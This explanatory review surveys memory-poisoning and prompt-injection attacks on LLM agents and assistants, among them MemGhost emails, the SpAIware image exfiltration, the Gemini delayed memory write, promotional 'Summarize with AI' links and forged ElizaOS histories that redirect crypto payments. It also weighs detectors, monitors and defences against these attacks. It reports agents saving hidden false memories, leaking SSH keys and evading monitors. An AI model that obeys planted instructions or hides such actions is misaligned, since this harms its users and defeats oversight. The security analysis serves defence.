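Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect each query before the agent acted on it. With an instruction written specifically for the patient and drug swaps, GPT-4o caught 261 of 270 malicious queries to EHRAgent, but none of the 225 sent to the other two agents. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 82 of those 225 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions about MIMIC-III, which would make the agent close to useless for clinicians.

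Sunil and colleagues built a defence with two layers. The first, a guard, screens queries and the agent's output for suspicious phrases and dangerous code. The second gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, stores only those that score well, and lowers the scores as records age. They sent 101 malicious queries to two versions of the system, each using one model as both agent and guard.

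With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 records that reached the second layer, so neither malicious nor useful records entered the memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave every one a perfect score, although 54 of them were malicious. Those 54 contained a marker phrase that the guard's keyword check was designed to catch. Filtering at retrieval could not remove them, because they scored as high as the genuine records.

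The trust score reflected how confident the model was, and a well-worded false claim can raise that confidence. Part of the score also came from comparing answers with the dataset's correct ones, which a hospital would not have. Dong and colleagues note that lowering the scores of old records does little against an attacker who can plant a new one just before the victim's query. Sunil and colleagues propose checking a claimed change against a database that users cannot alter. For attacks that swap one patient for another, this looks more promising than another filter, because the hospital's own system can confirm whether a patient's number has changed.

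### Separate memories and what they cost

Both attacks depend on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate one, a nurse's MEXTRA query would retrieve only the nurse's own requests, and a planted record would mislead only the person who planted it. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack someone else's account, but that is much harder than typing questions into one's own, and each stolen account would give access to only one person's memory.

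Giving each user a separate memory does not protect them from the tools the agent connects to. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes one such attack, SPORE, which works through a tool's responses. A hostile instruction stays in the agent's short-term memory, and later tool responses contain only triggers, which are pieces of text chosen to retrieve different parts of the user's saved records. SPORE extracted 47% of the records with 20 triggers and 80% with no limit on triggers. Hostile documents and emails can also reach a separate memory, because the user's own agent reads them.

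Giving each user a separate memory stops people from benefiting from one another's work. Sunil and colleagues describe shared memory as necessary in their hospital setting because questions from one member of staff are useful to the rest. An agent with separate memories has to learn the same method again for each person, and new users start with no examples. Some products are designed to share memory. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, which keeps one memory for everyone in a channel. Such a product can separate one channel's memory from another's, but members of the same channel can still plant records in the memory they share.

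A compromise would be to share methods but keep personal details private. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* suggests removing identifying details before the agent saves a request, but warns that this may make the record less useful as an example. Removing them would limit what MEXTRA can reveal about individual patients, and MINJA's patient swap would have no patient number to attach to. The drug swap could still work, because drug names don't identify anyone and the agent needs them to reuse the method.

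## False memories planted by documents and emails

An attacker can plant a false memory in an agent without having an account on it. MINJA's attacker had to type queries, but agents also save information from the documents, web pages and emails they read for their users, and outsiders write many of those. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure, and hidden text in the brochure gets the assistant to save a note that the user always wants exported files sent to an address the attacker controls. The summary looks normal, but when the user exports a spreadsheet weeks later, the assistant sends the attacker a copy.

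As with any poisoned memory, the attack works only if the assistant saves the note, retrieves it and acts on it. A headline figure may measure only one of these steps, and readers can easily mistake it for the success rate of the whole attack.

### Three separate rates

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the three steps on six models. The attacker in this study can alter a document the user gives the assistant, but can't see the system prompt or the memory and takes no part in later conversations.

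The researchers first looked for wording that would make the assistant save almost any false memory from almost any document. One language model generated wordings, and a second suggested why each failed attempt hadn't worked, such as the assistant treating the text as untrusted. The first model then generated new wordings. The attacker can also rephrase the false memory so that its embedding is closer to the embeddings of questions the user is likely to ask.

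They tested the wording on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, with documents including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about conversation, such as a user's preference or belief. In the other 200, it was about actions, such as how to handle files. To measure the later steps, they put false memories among harmless ones and opened a new session without the document. The table covers requests related to the false memory, on assistants where the model itself decides what to save.

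| Model | Conversation: saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | Action: saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
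| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's abstract reports that poisoned memories changed actions in 60–89% of cases. This range comes from the last column and covers only cases where the memory was retrieved. The introduction calls the same range a retrieval rate, but the actual retrieval rates were higher. The use rates have margins of error of up to ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

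Across all the steps combined, 41.0–73.9% of attacks with conversational memories succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 3.0–66.0% for action memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate for action memories. It saved very few of them but acted on 60% of those it retrieved, so its three rates multiply to 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or just under 4%. Almost all of its resistance comes from the saving step, which would not help a user whose memory had acquired the false note in some other way.

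When users asked about unrelated subjects, assistants retrieved the false memories for only 3–18% of requests, and the whole attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. The attacker therefore has to guess a subject the user will return to. False memories meant for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to get saved, and companies have already tried to plant recommendations in real assistants.

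The saving rate also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's, but less in set-ups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's. Rates also fell when a separate program chose what to keep, from 99.8% to 75.0% for conversational memories on GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Finally, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the counts show that the method works on real products but are weak evidence of how often it does.

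### One email, with no second try

An attacker who sends an email usually can't see what the recipient's agent does with it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MemGhost, an attack designed for this situation. The attacker sends a single email, never hears back and doesn't know which model the agent uses. For the attack to succeed, the agent must save a false memory, not mention it in its reply and act on it in a later session.

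Their main target was OpenClaw, which can edit its own memory files with its ordinary file tools. It can therefore read an email and write to its memory in the same run, without the user asking it to remember anything.

The researchers trained a language model to write the emails, using a simplified copy of such an agent for practice. After each attempt, another model scored how convincingly the agent had recorded the false memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. The score also depended on where the agent stored the memory. A note in a file that the agent loads every session got full marks, while one in storage that the agent has to search got a fifth of that. After training, the model could write an email for a new false memory in one pass.

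The test used a real mail server, with one hostile email hidden among harmless ones. The agent checked the inbox either when the user asked or on a schedule in the background, in which case it might not message the user at all. In the background runs with GPT-5.4, OpenClaw saved the false memory in 96.4% of the 56 test cases, and the attack met all three conditions in 87.5%. When the user asked for the check, the attack met all three in 75.0%. It succeeded less often with Claude Sonnet 4.6, meeting all three conditions in 71.4% of cases in the background and 48.2% when the user asked. The paper's abstract attributes the 71.4% to Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a kit for building agents, but the results section attributes it to OpenClaw.

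The emails also worked on agents that the training had not imitated. In background runs with GPT-5.4, the attack fully succeeded in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw, another personal agent, and 82.1% on Hermes. The success rate was 85.7% on both OpenClaw and Hermes after the researchers replaced the agents' memory files with Mem0, which stores memories in a searchable database.

MiniMax-M2.5 saved 98.2% of the false memories with the user present, but its tendency to print its reasoning in its replies revealed the attack, so full success fell to 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues point out that better agents, which work silently and answer briefly, may make such an attack harder to notice.

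These rates probably overstate how often an unscreened false memory would change an agent's behaviour. The researchers wrote 200 candidate memories directly into OpenClaw's memory, with GPT-5.4 as the model, and drew their test cases from the 108 that changed its behaviour. The 87.5% is still good evidence about saving and concealment. The study also assumes that users look at neither the agent's tool calls nor its memory files. That seems fair for most people, though a user who did look could undo the attack.

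### Agents that save more and load more

Whether an attack works depends on the agent as well as the wording of the email. The first section gave Dash and colleagues' average results for OpenClaw and Hermes on MPBench, their benchmark of 3,240 cases. The table separates the results by the four ways of writing to memory. "Used later" is the share of saved entries that influenced a later session.

| What the attacker supplies | How it enters memory | OpenClaw: saved | Used later | Hermes: saved | Used later |
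|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | Instruction in the text | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| A command that takes effect when the user next agrees to something | Instruction in the text | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| The same claim repeated many times | Summary of a long session | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| A plausible false fact | Standing policy to keep useful information | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
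| A made-up record of a past success | Standing policy to keep useful information | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A task with a hostile step | Saved procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The gap is clearest for the plausible false fact, where multiplying the two rates gives about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference must come from their software. Hermes has a looser saving policy and automatic loading, and it starts summarising at only 2,200 characters. The comparison can't separate the effects of these three choices because the agents differ in all of them.

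Saved procedures carry a further risk because Hermes revises a procedure after using it and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Dash and colleagues warn that a hostile step could become more entrenched with each revision, as later steps come to depend on it.

### Coding agents that resisted the write

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the high saving rates. They could not reliably make Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, overwrite its own memory files after reading hostile outside content. They describe this as early exploration and give no rates.

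The effort put into the wording probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of hand-written command for comparison, and all of them failed every time on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while MemGhost's trained emails often worked. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed conversational memories in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of them, compared with 99.8% when the wording was optimised. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that coding agents may also guard these files more closely.

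Gadgil and colleagues then planted the hostile text in the files themselves and ran each attack ten times per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed a rule to print the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. But Opus installed an outdated package with known flaws in nine trials, and GPT-5.5 did in eight. GPT-5.5 followed a rule to recommend a particular credit card in all ten trials, while Opus never did. Each rule was in a different file, so the results don't show which goal is easiest to achieve in general.

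In a longer test, Opus recognised the credit-card rule as a likely injection and ignored it, but left it in the file in nine of ten trials. In the case the researchers describe, it asked the user whether to delete the lines. A weaker model that later opens the file might obey the rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the SSH rule in six of ten first sessions and in all ten later ones, apparently because the code it had already written made the rule look like normal practice.

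GPT-5.2 didn't install the outdated package in any of its ten single-session trials. In one example, though, it copied the instruction into its most trusted file and told the user to install the package, so not installing it wasn't necessarily a sign of caution.

### The same hostile text in five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared memory systems by following one piece of hostile text through each. They added it to a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, for up to 34 more sessions when the work was all of one kind and up to 59 when it was mixed. The five systems organise memory differently:

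- A-MEM keeps linked notes.
- Graphiti stores relations between people and things.
- Letta has a small core memory that is always in the model's input, with further storage behind it.
- Mem0 extracts short facts.
- Memora links facts to the episodes they came from.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with hostile text tuned to each system. The last column comes from a harder test, in which the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the agent switched between four kinds of work.

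| Memory system | Saved | Retrieved in later sessions | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, with a long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.85% | 93.37% | 44.01% | 4.66% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.61% | 9.31% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 95.70% | 72.21% | 46.26% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 77.42% | 71.65% | 21.02% | 2.58% |
| Memora | 98.92% | 92.81% | 29.76% | 5.32% |

Graphiti saved the hostile text every time but rarely retrieved it. In one run that the researchers examined, it had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only a list of relations that left out the instruction. Mem0 didn't save some of the text in the first place, probably because it extracts facts from a session and discards the rest.

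A long history of harmless conversations weakened the attack on every system, much as genuine patient records weakened MINJA. Switching between kinds of work also lowered the rates, so both changes contributed to the drop between the last two columns. Low rates per task can still add up. With the long history, Memora's hostile text affected at least one later task in 45.16% of runs.

Letta went from the most affected system to the least. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core memory, so the hostile text rarely got there. This qualifies the finding about Hermes. Loading memory automatically gives a false note more influence once it is stored, but it can be harder to plant one in a memory that is already full of useful material.

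The agents also made copies of the hostile text. When an agent follows a false memory, it may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the instruction. With the tuned text, more than half of the Letta sessions that retrieved the attack retrieved a copy, usually alongside the original. For A-MEM the share was about 63%. A user who deletes the original note may therefore leave the attack in place.

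### Why prompt-injection detectors missed these attacks

Most prompt-injection detectors look for text that gives orders, so they can miss a false memory written as a plain statement. One MPBench example is a network document stating that staff normally re-enter their Wi-Fi credentials at a certain address. The statement is hostile only because the address belongs to the attacker, which a detector cannot determine from the wording.

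Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. PromptArmor did best, catching 67.67% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84.44% of attacks with visible signs, such as commands or heavy repetition, but only 42.50% of those that read like normal content. DataFilter caught only 23% of attacks and flagged 53.33% of harmless text. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for attacks that read like normal content from 18.34% to 46.66%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33% to 5.33%.

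Defences at other points also did poorly against MemGhost. Zhang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 91.59% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content, still saved the false memory 49.07% of the time. AgentDoG, which compares everything the agent did with what the user asked for, missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude Code SDK. An agent that reads email is supposed to save useful facts from it, so saving a false one doesn't look unusual.

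The attack is even harder to detect because the damage happens in a later session, when a monitor would see only an agent following what appears to be its user's preference.

### Source labels

Developers can label outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped documents in these labels and added a strict reminder not to form memories from them. This cut the share of conversational memories that GPT-5.5 saved from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude and Gemini saved none. But GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek 78.8%. Dash and colleagues also labelled their hostile emails and web pages as untrusted data, and the agents still saved much of it.

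Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to improve the system prompt's rules on saving, and the rate for conversational memories dropped below 7% on all six models. When they let the attacker tune the hostile text against the new rules, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

These rules did not stop the models from saving what users directly asked them to save. But users may also want an agent to save a delivery date from an email without being told to, and a strict rule against learning from outside text would prevent this. The check on direct requests doesn't measure that loss.

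A saved memory can also carry a label recording where it came from. Dash and colleagues recommend this so that the agent can give less weight to a claim from a stranger's email, but they did not test it. The copies that Yang and colleagues observed suggest that the label could be lost when an agent rewrites a memory or records acting on it. Unless the label is copied too, the new entry will look like the agent's own experience.

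### User confirmation

Zhang and colleagues simulated a careful user who asks the agent to report what it checked and what it did. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the share of attacks that succeeded and stayed fully hidden fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. However, the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory changed its later behaviour in 48.2%. The user would still have to read the reply, understand it and delete the note. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Claude Code SDK, the attack stayed hidden in 25% of cases even when the user asked.

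Requiring the user's approval before the agent saves anything would be a stronger defense, but attackers can exploit a vague request for approval. In MPBench, hostile text designed to take effect when the user agreed to something got into OpenClaw's memory 67.89% of the time, far more often than a direct command. A confirmation would have to show the exact note and where it came from. Approval is also a problem for background runs, because nobody is there to answer.

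Requiring approval for every note would also make a self-learning agent much less convenient. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for changes to the most influential files, such as those the agent loads at every start. This seems a sensible compromise, because those files change less often and do the most harm when they are wrong. However, it leaves ordinary notes unprotected, so an attacker could still plant a false bank account number in one.

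### Filtering before and after saving

A filter can examine the proposed memory instead of the incoming email. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes how one such monitor, Watcher, failed. An email gave the agent OpenClaw a false rule about who should receive certain messages and a plausible compliance reason for it. Watcher detected the change of recipient but accepted the reason, and the rule went into memory. When the user later asked the agent to write to a colleague, it would add the attacker as a hidden recipient. This is a single case, but it shows that a monitor that judges claims by how reasonable they sound can let a false one through.

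Pulipaka and colleagues had better results with a scanner that finds and removes hostile passages before the assistant reads a document. The best version scored above 0.96 for locating them. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations also separated poisoned documents from clean ones, scoring 0.93–0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods targeted the researchers' own attack, which contains an instruction to save something. A plain false statement contains less for them to detect. The classifiers also need the model's activations, which customers of a closed model can't access.

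Defenders can also filter memories twice, when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked five agents with disguised emails, which entered memory about 98% of the time and changed behaviour about 60% of the time. Their defence, AM-Sentry, applies a policy on what to save, at one of three levels of strictness, and can also screen each memory again on retrieval. They report that attacks succeeded far less often, with little loss of usefulness. The second check can catch a note that looked harmless by itself but is plainly out of place in the current task.

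The simplest way to filter out false memories is to save less. In MPBench, OpenClaw's cautious saving policy kept out more than 90% of plausible false facts without any detector. The policy presumably also keeps out some true facts, but MPBench doesn't measure how many.

### Expiry

An agent can delete memories after a set time to limit how long a false one can do harm. This doesn't stop an attack that takes effect the next day, and it also removes old facts that are still true, such as a user's allergy.

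MemoryDojo did not test expiry, but its longer runs indicate where it might help. On four of the five systems, the hostile text affected fewer tasks as more sessions passed, which means much of the harm came early, before most expiry dates would take effect. On Letta, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so expiry would be more useful there. But when an agent copies a memory, the copy gets a newer date. For expiry to work, the copy would have to keep the original's date, which is possible only if the system records where each memory came from.

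## Companies that tried to write themselves into assistants' memories

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that 31 companies had tried to get AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources. The report is some of the best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory, although Microsoft did not establish how many of the attempts worked. The companies used ordinary web links, a method that takes far less skill than the attacks a researcher had already demonstrated on ChatGPT and Gemini.

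### Stealing conversations through ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 and extended it to most free and paid plans that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT through indirect prompt injection. OpenAI classified this as a model safety issue rather than a security issue and closed his report.

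A month later, he sent OpenAI a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal data. He describes it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked on ChatGPT's macOS app as follows:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted document or web page.
2. Instructions in the page make ChatGPT save a memory.
3. The memory tells ChatGPT to include an image from the attacker's server in its replies, with the user's text in the image's web address.
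4. The app requests the image, and the request delivers the text to the attacker.

ChatGPT applied the memory in every new conversation, so the leak continued long after the user left the page. The image could also be invisible.

Rehberger had reported leaks through images in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. OpenAI responded that December by checking image addresses in the web version, but the phone and macOS apps lacked an effective check. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, shortly before Rehberger published the attack. The fix stopped the app from leaking text this way, but an attacker could still use a web page to plant false information in the assistant's memory.

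In December 2024, the security firm Tenable told OpenAI about another way to attack ChatGPT's memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could leave instructions in the comments of a popular website. If a user asked for a summary of the page, ChatGPT's search feature could pass the instructions on to ChatGPT itself, which could then save false memories or reveal existing ones, which can be very personal. Columbia Journalism Review describes an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, in which 28% contained information that EU privacy law classes as sensitive.

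### A delayed write to Gemini's memory

Google's Gemini had some protection against this kind of attack because it generally would not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted content. Rehberger showed how to get around this by delaying the memory write in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025).

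He hid instructions in a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. The instructions made Gemini end its summary with an order to save false details once the user gave a short reply, and ask a question that invited such a reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the order as the user's own and saved that he was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. MPBench later included attacks that wait for the user's agreement in much the same way.

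Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and left its product team to decide whether to fix the problem. The low ratings had some basis, because the user has to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the list of saved information. Rehberger argued that the effect on an individual could still be serious, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving anything.

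The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the work under the title *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), although it was a researcher's test on an account he had paid for.

### A link that makes the request for the user

Most major assistants support links that open the assistant with a request already in its input box. A website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button, so that visitors don't have to copy the article into the assistant.

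The companies in Microsoft's report each used a link to ask the assistant to summarise the page and also to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source for future citations. The visitor got the summary, but the assistant might also save a memory the visitor had never intended to create.

Microsoft demonstrated this with an invented website about productivity. After a user clicked the "Summarize with AI" button, the assistant's list of memories included the site as a trusted source. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes a screenshot in which the link contained the site's claim to be the best source of productivity advice, but the saved memory treated the site as the user's own preferred source.

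Several defences against hostile documents and emails don't work against requests that come from links. Such a request arrives as the user's own message, so source labels don't apply to it, and rules that let users save whatever they ask for would probably allow it. However, the software around the model can detect that the text came from a link, so it could block these requests from saving memories or require the user's confirmation first.

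Months earlier, in June 2025, the marketer Yesilyurt (2025) had published instructions for the buttons in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*. He called the approach "SEO for AI memory", after search engine optimisation, the practice of getting a website to rank higher in search results, and presented it as a response to falling traffic from Google. He suggested that shops use it before Black Friday, so that their customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when customers asked what to buy. He also offered a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress, a common system for running websites.

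Yesilyurt presented screenshots of traffic from assistants as his results, but these can't separate the effect of a saved memory from the effect of the click itself. He expected few visitors to click and warned that the method might not work well for people on ChatGPT's free plan. In his follow-up, *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), he reported that within days hundreds of people had responded and some teams had started testing the method. Microsoft later traced the practice to publicly available tools, including his link generator.

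### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's security researchers came across the practice while investigating prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). They reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic, looking for requests designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes.

Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts (more than 50, according to the report's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. The most aggressive contained instructions for the assistant to remember a full sales pitch, including product features.

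The study is good evidence that companies were trying this, since the requests were written out in the links. It contains much less evidence about the effect, because Microsoft counted distinct prompts and the companies behind them, not how often assistants saved, retrieved or used the memories. Its report includes a search that security teams can use to find employees who clicked such links, but no count of clicks.

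Microsoft's test showed that an assistant could save such a memory, but it did not measure how often this happened to real users. Microsoft reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Researchers could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had previously reported in Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. This suggests that some attempts had once worked, but Microsoft gives no success rate. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are invented scenarios.

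The true number of companies could also be higher, because the researchers looked at links in emails and would have missed a button that appeared only on a website. And 60 days of one company's data can't show how common the buttons are across the web.

Researchers would find it hard to measure whether a saved memory changed an assistant's recommendations, even with access to users' accounts. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* mentions research by SparkToro, which found that assistants' brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query. A single recommendation for a company therefore proves little. Researchers would have to ask the same questions many times, with and without the saved memory, and compare how often the assistant recommended the company.

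### How attempts became successes in later reports

Some later accounts treat Microsoft's count as a count of successful attacks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) attributes to Microsoft the claim that the technique worked against Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. But Microsoft had reported attempts against several assistants and said the results varied.

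AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* goes further and says that the buttons injected commands into assistants' memories and that most users didn't know their assistant had been compromised. It then cites MINJA's injection rate of over 95%, which comes from laboratory tests of a different attack.

Microsoft's wording encouraged this reading. The company referred to "attempts" when describing the study's scope, but wrote elsewhere in the report that the most aggressive examples injected marketing copy directly into AI memory. Other outlets were more careful. Search Engine Journal wrote that the instruction could influence recommendations *if* it entered the assistant's memory, and Columbia Journalism Review wrote that companies "had tried" the technique.

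### Whether attackers use it

Nine months after Microsoft's report, practitioners still described memory poisoning mainly as a technique used by researchers. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, said that attackers did not yet use it widely, according to O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026).

This is compatible with Microsoft's findings, because Kasabji was talking about attackers and Microsoft had found businesses promoting themselves. A company that wants more recommendations can show every visitor the same link and benefit if a few assistants save it. A thief usually needs a particular false memory, such as a changed bank account number, to reach someone who will later act on it, so ordinary phishing may be easier.

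The better-known cases from the rest of 2026 also came from researchers. Cisco's disclosure of MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code described earlier, led to a repair. The security firm Forcepoint used hidden text on a web page to plant a fake travel company in an assistant's memory, and the assistant later recommended the company. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes this as a proof of concept. Neither case confirms that a criminal has harmed anyone this way.

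Some promotional injections don't target memory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of live web pages, describes a page with instructions for AI crawlers to write a positive review of an Excel tutorial. The instructions could distort a summary of that page, but the effect would normally end with the session.

The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are none. Someone who follows a bad recommendation may never suspect the assistant's memory, especially if the memory is weeks old. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco says untrusted data can mix with trusted data and then pass for normal reasoning, making it very hard to trace. Kasabji's assessment is still the best guide to current practice, but threat analysts might not see well-hidden attacks.

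### Where marketing ends and tampering begins

In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant who works with food bloggers, defends the buttons. He points out that readers already copy recipes into ChatGPT and that a button makes this easier. He compares a site saved in an assistant's memory to a bookmark, because the memory belongs to one user and doesn't retrain the model or change anyone else's results. He objects to hidden instructions and thinks users should be able to see exactly what a button will send.

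The buttons have legitimate uses. On one large food blog, visitors clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe and 1,531 times to adapt it to a diet, but only 745 times for a summary. None of these tasks requires the assistant to remember the blog as an authority. Markee found no evidence that the buttons increase citations by assistants at scale. Visits to the blog from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart, but this may be because many more people were using ChatGPT.

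Markee's distinction between visible and hidden requests is harder to apply than it seems. He approves of a request for the assistant to summarise a recipe and associate the blog with expertise in air fryer cod. Microsoft's examples of poisoning are requests for a summary and then for the assistant to remember a site as an authoritative source. The wording is nearly the same, so the difference must be in what the user knows and agrees to.

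Visitors can tell from a button labelled "Remember this site" that the assistant will save something, but not from one labelled "Summarize with AI". The full request is in the link, but to see it they have to hover over the button and read a long web address, and phone users usually can't hover. Markee says users can edit or ignore the request before running it, while Microsoft says it runs automatically after the click. Assistants may differ on this. If the request runs immediately, the user has no real chance to refuse.

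The content of the memory matters too. A note that the user saved a recipe records something the user did, whereas a note that the site is an authority records the company's opinion of itself, which the assistant may later treat as the user's. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements on someone's computer without their informed consent. The comparison fits the summary buttons well, because they add a lasting advertisement to a service the user asked for, but it fits an openly labelled bookmark much less well.

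Microsoft advises users to check where such buttons lead and to review their saved memories. It also suggests that security teams search links for words such as "remember", "future" and "cite". This would catch many of the known examples but also flag a harmless request to summarise an article about the future of farming. The published search for emails looks for the assistant's name in the link's domain, so it could miss a shortened link. Yesilyurt recommends link shorteners for tracking clicks, so some companies may already use them.

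Asking the user to confirm before the assistant saves a note would work better here than for an agent that reads email in the background, because the person who clicked is present to answer. If the assistant showed the exact note, someone who only wanted a summary would see what the company had added, and someone who wanted a bookmark could still accept it.

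## Altered plans and task histories: ElizaOS and web agents

Unlike a false memory, which mostly changes what an agent believes, an altered plan changes what the agent does next. A task such as booking a trip may take dozens of model calls, so the software stores the planned steps and a record of what the agent has done, and gives both to the model before each new step.

If a stored plan looks like a sensible way to carry out the user's request, the model continues it as if it had made the plan itself. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compares the record to the agent's notebook, which the agent trusts without question.

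### One extra step

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to order a box of printer paper for under €30. The agent stores this plan:

1. Search three shops for printer paper.
2. Put the cheapest suitable box in the basket.
3. Ask the user to confirm the order.
4. Pay.

Someone who can edit the stored plan inserts a step after the second one, telling the agent to add a €2 pack of pens. The user's request still mentions only paper, but the next time the software calls the model, the plan includes pens, and the agent adds them to the basket. The step doesn't look out of place, because people who buy paper often buy pens.

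The user might notice the pens when confirming the order. To avoid this, the attacker could also edit the record of past steps to show that the user has already confirmed. The agent would then go straight to payment.

### A planted conversation that redirected payments

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Its bots together managed more than $25 million when Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*. Add-on programs called plugins hold a wallet's private keys, so the model never sees them, but it does decide when a plugin makes a payment and to whom.

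The researchers began with ordinary prompt injection. They replied to an agent's post on X with a request for 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The agent paid them, first on a test network, where the coins have no value, and then with real money. The researchers then put tags around text from X and told the model to treat it as data, which stopped the attack.

This defence failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS keeps one history for all its users and apps and regularly includes it in the model's input. A similar payment in that history made the attacker's request look routine.

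An attacker can also write the history. The researchers showed this in four steps:

1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sends a message containing an invented conversation, laid out like ElizaOS's own records, in which payments go to the attacker's address. The message ends with a harmless question about flowers.
2. The agent answers the question about flowers but saves the whole message.
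3. On X, another user asks the agent to transfer some ether.
4. The software loads the shared history, and the agent sends the ether to the attacker's address.

As with MINJA, the attacker needed only an ordinary user's access to a shared memory. The redirected transfer took place on the test network, so real money moved in the study only through plain prompt injection.

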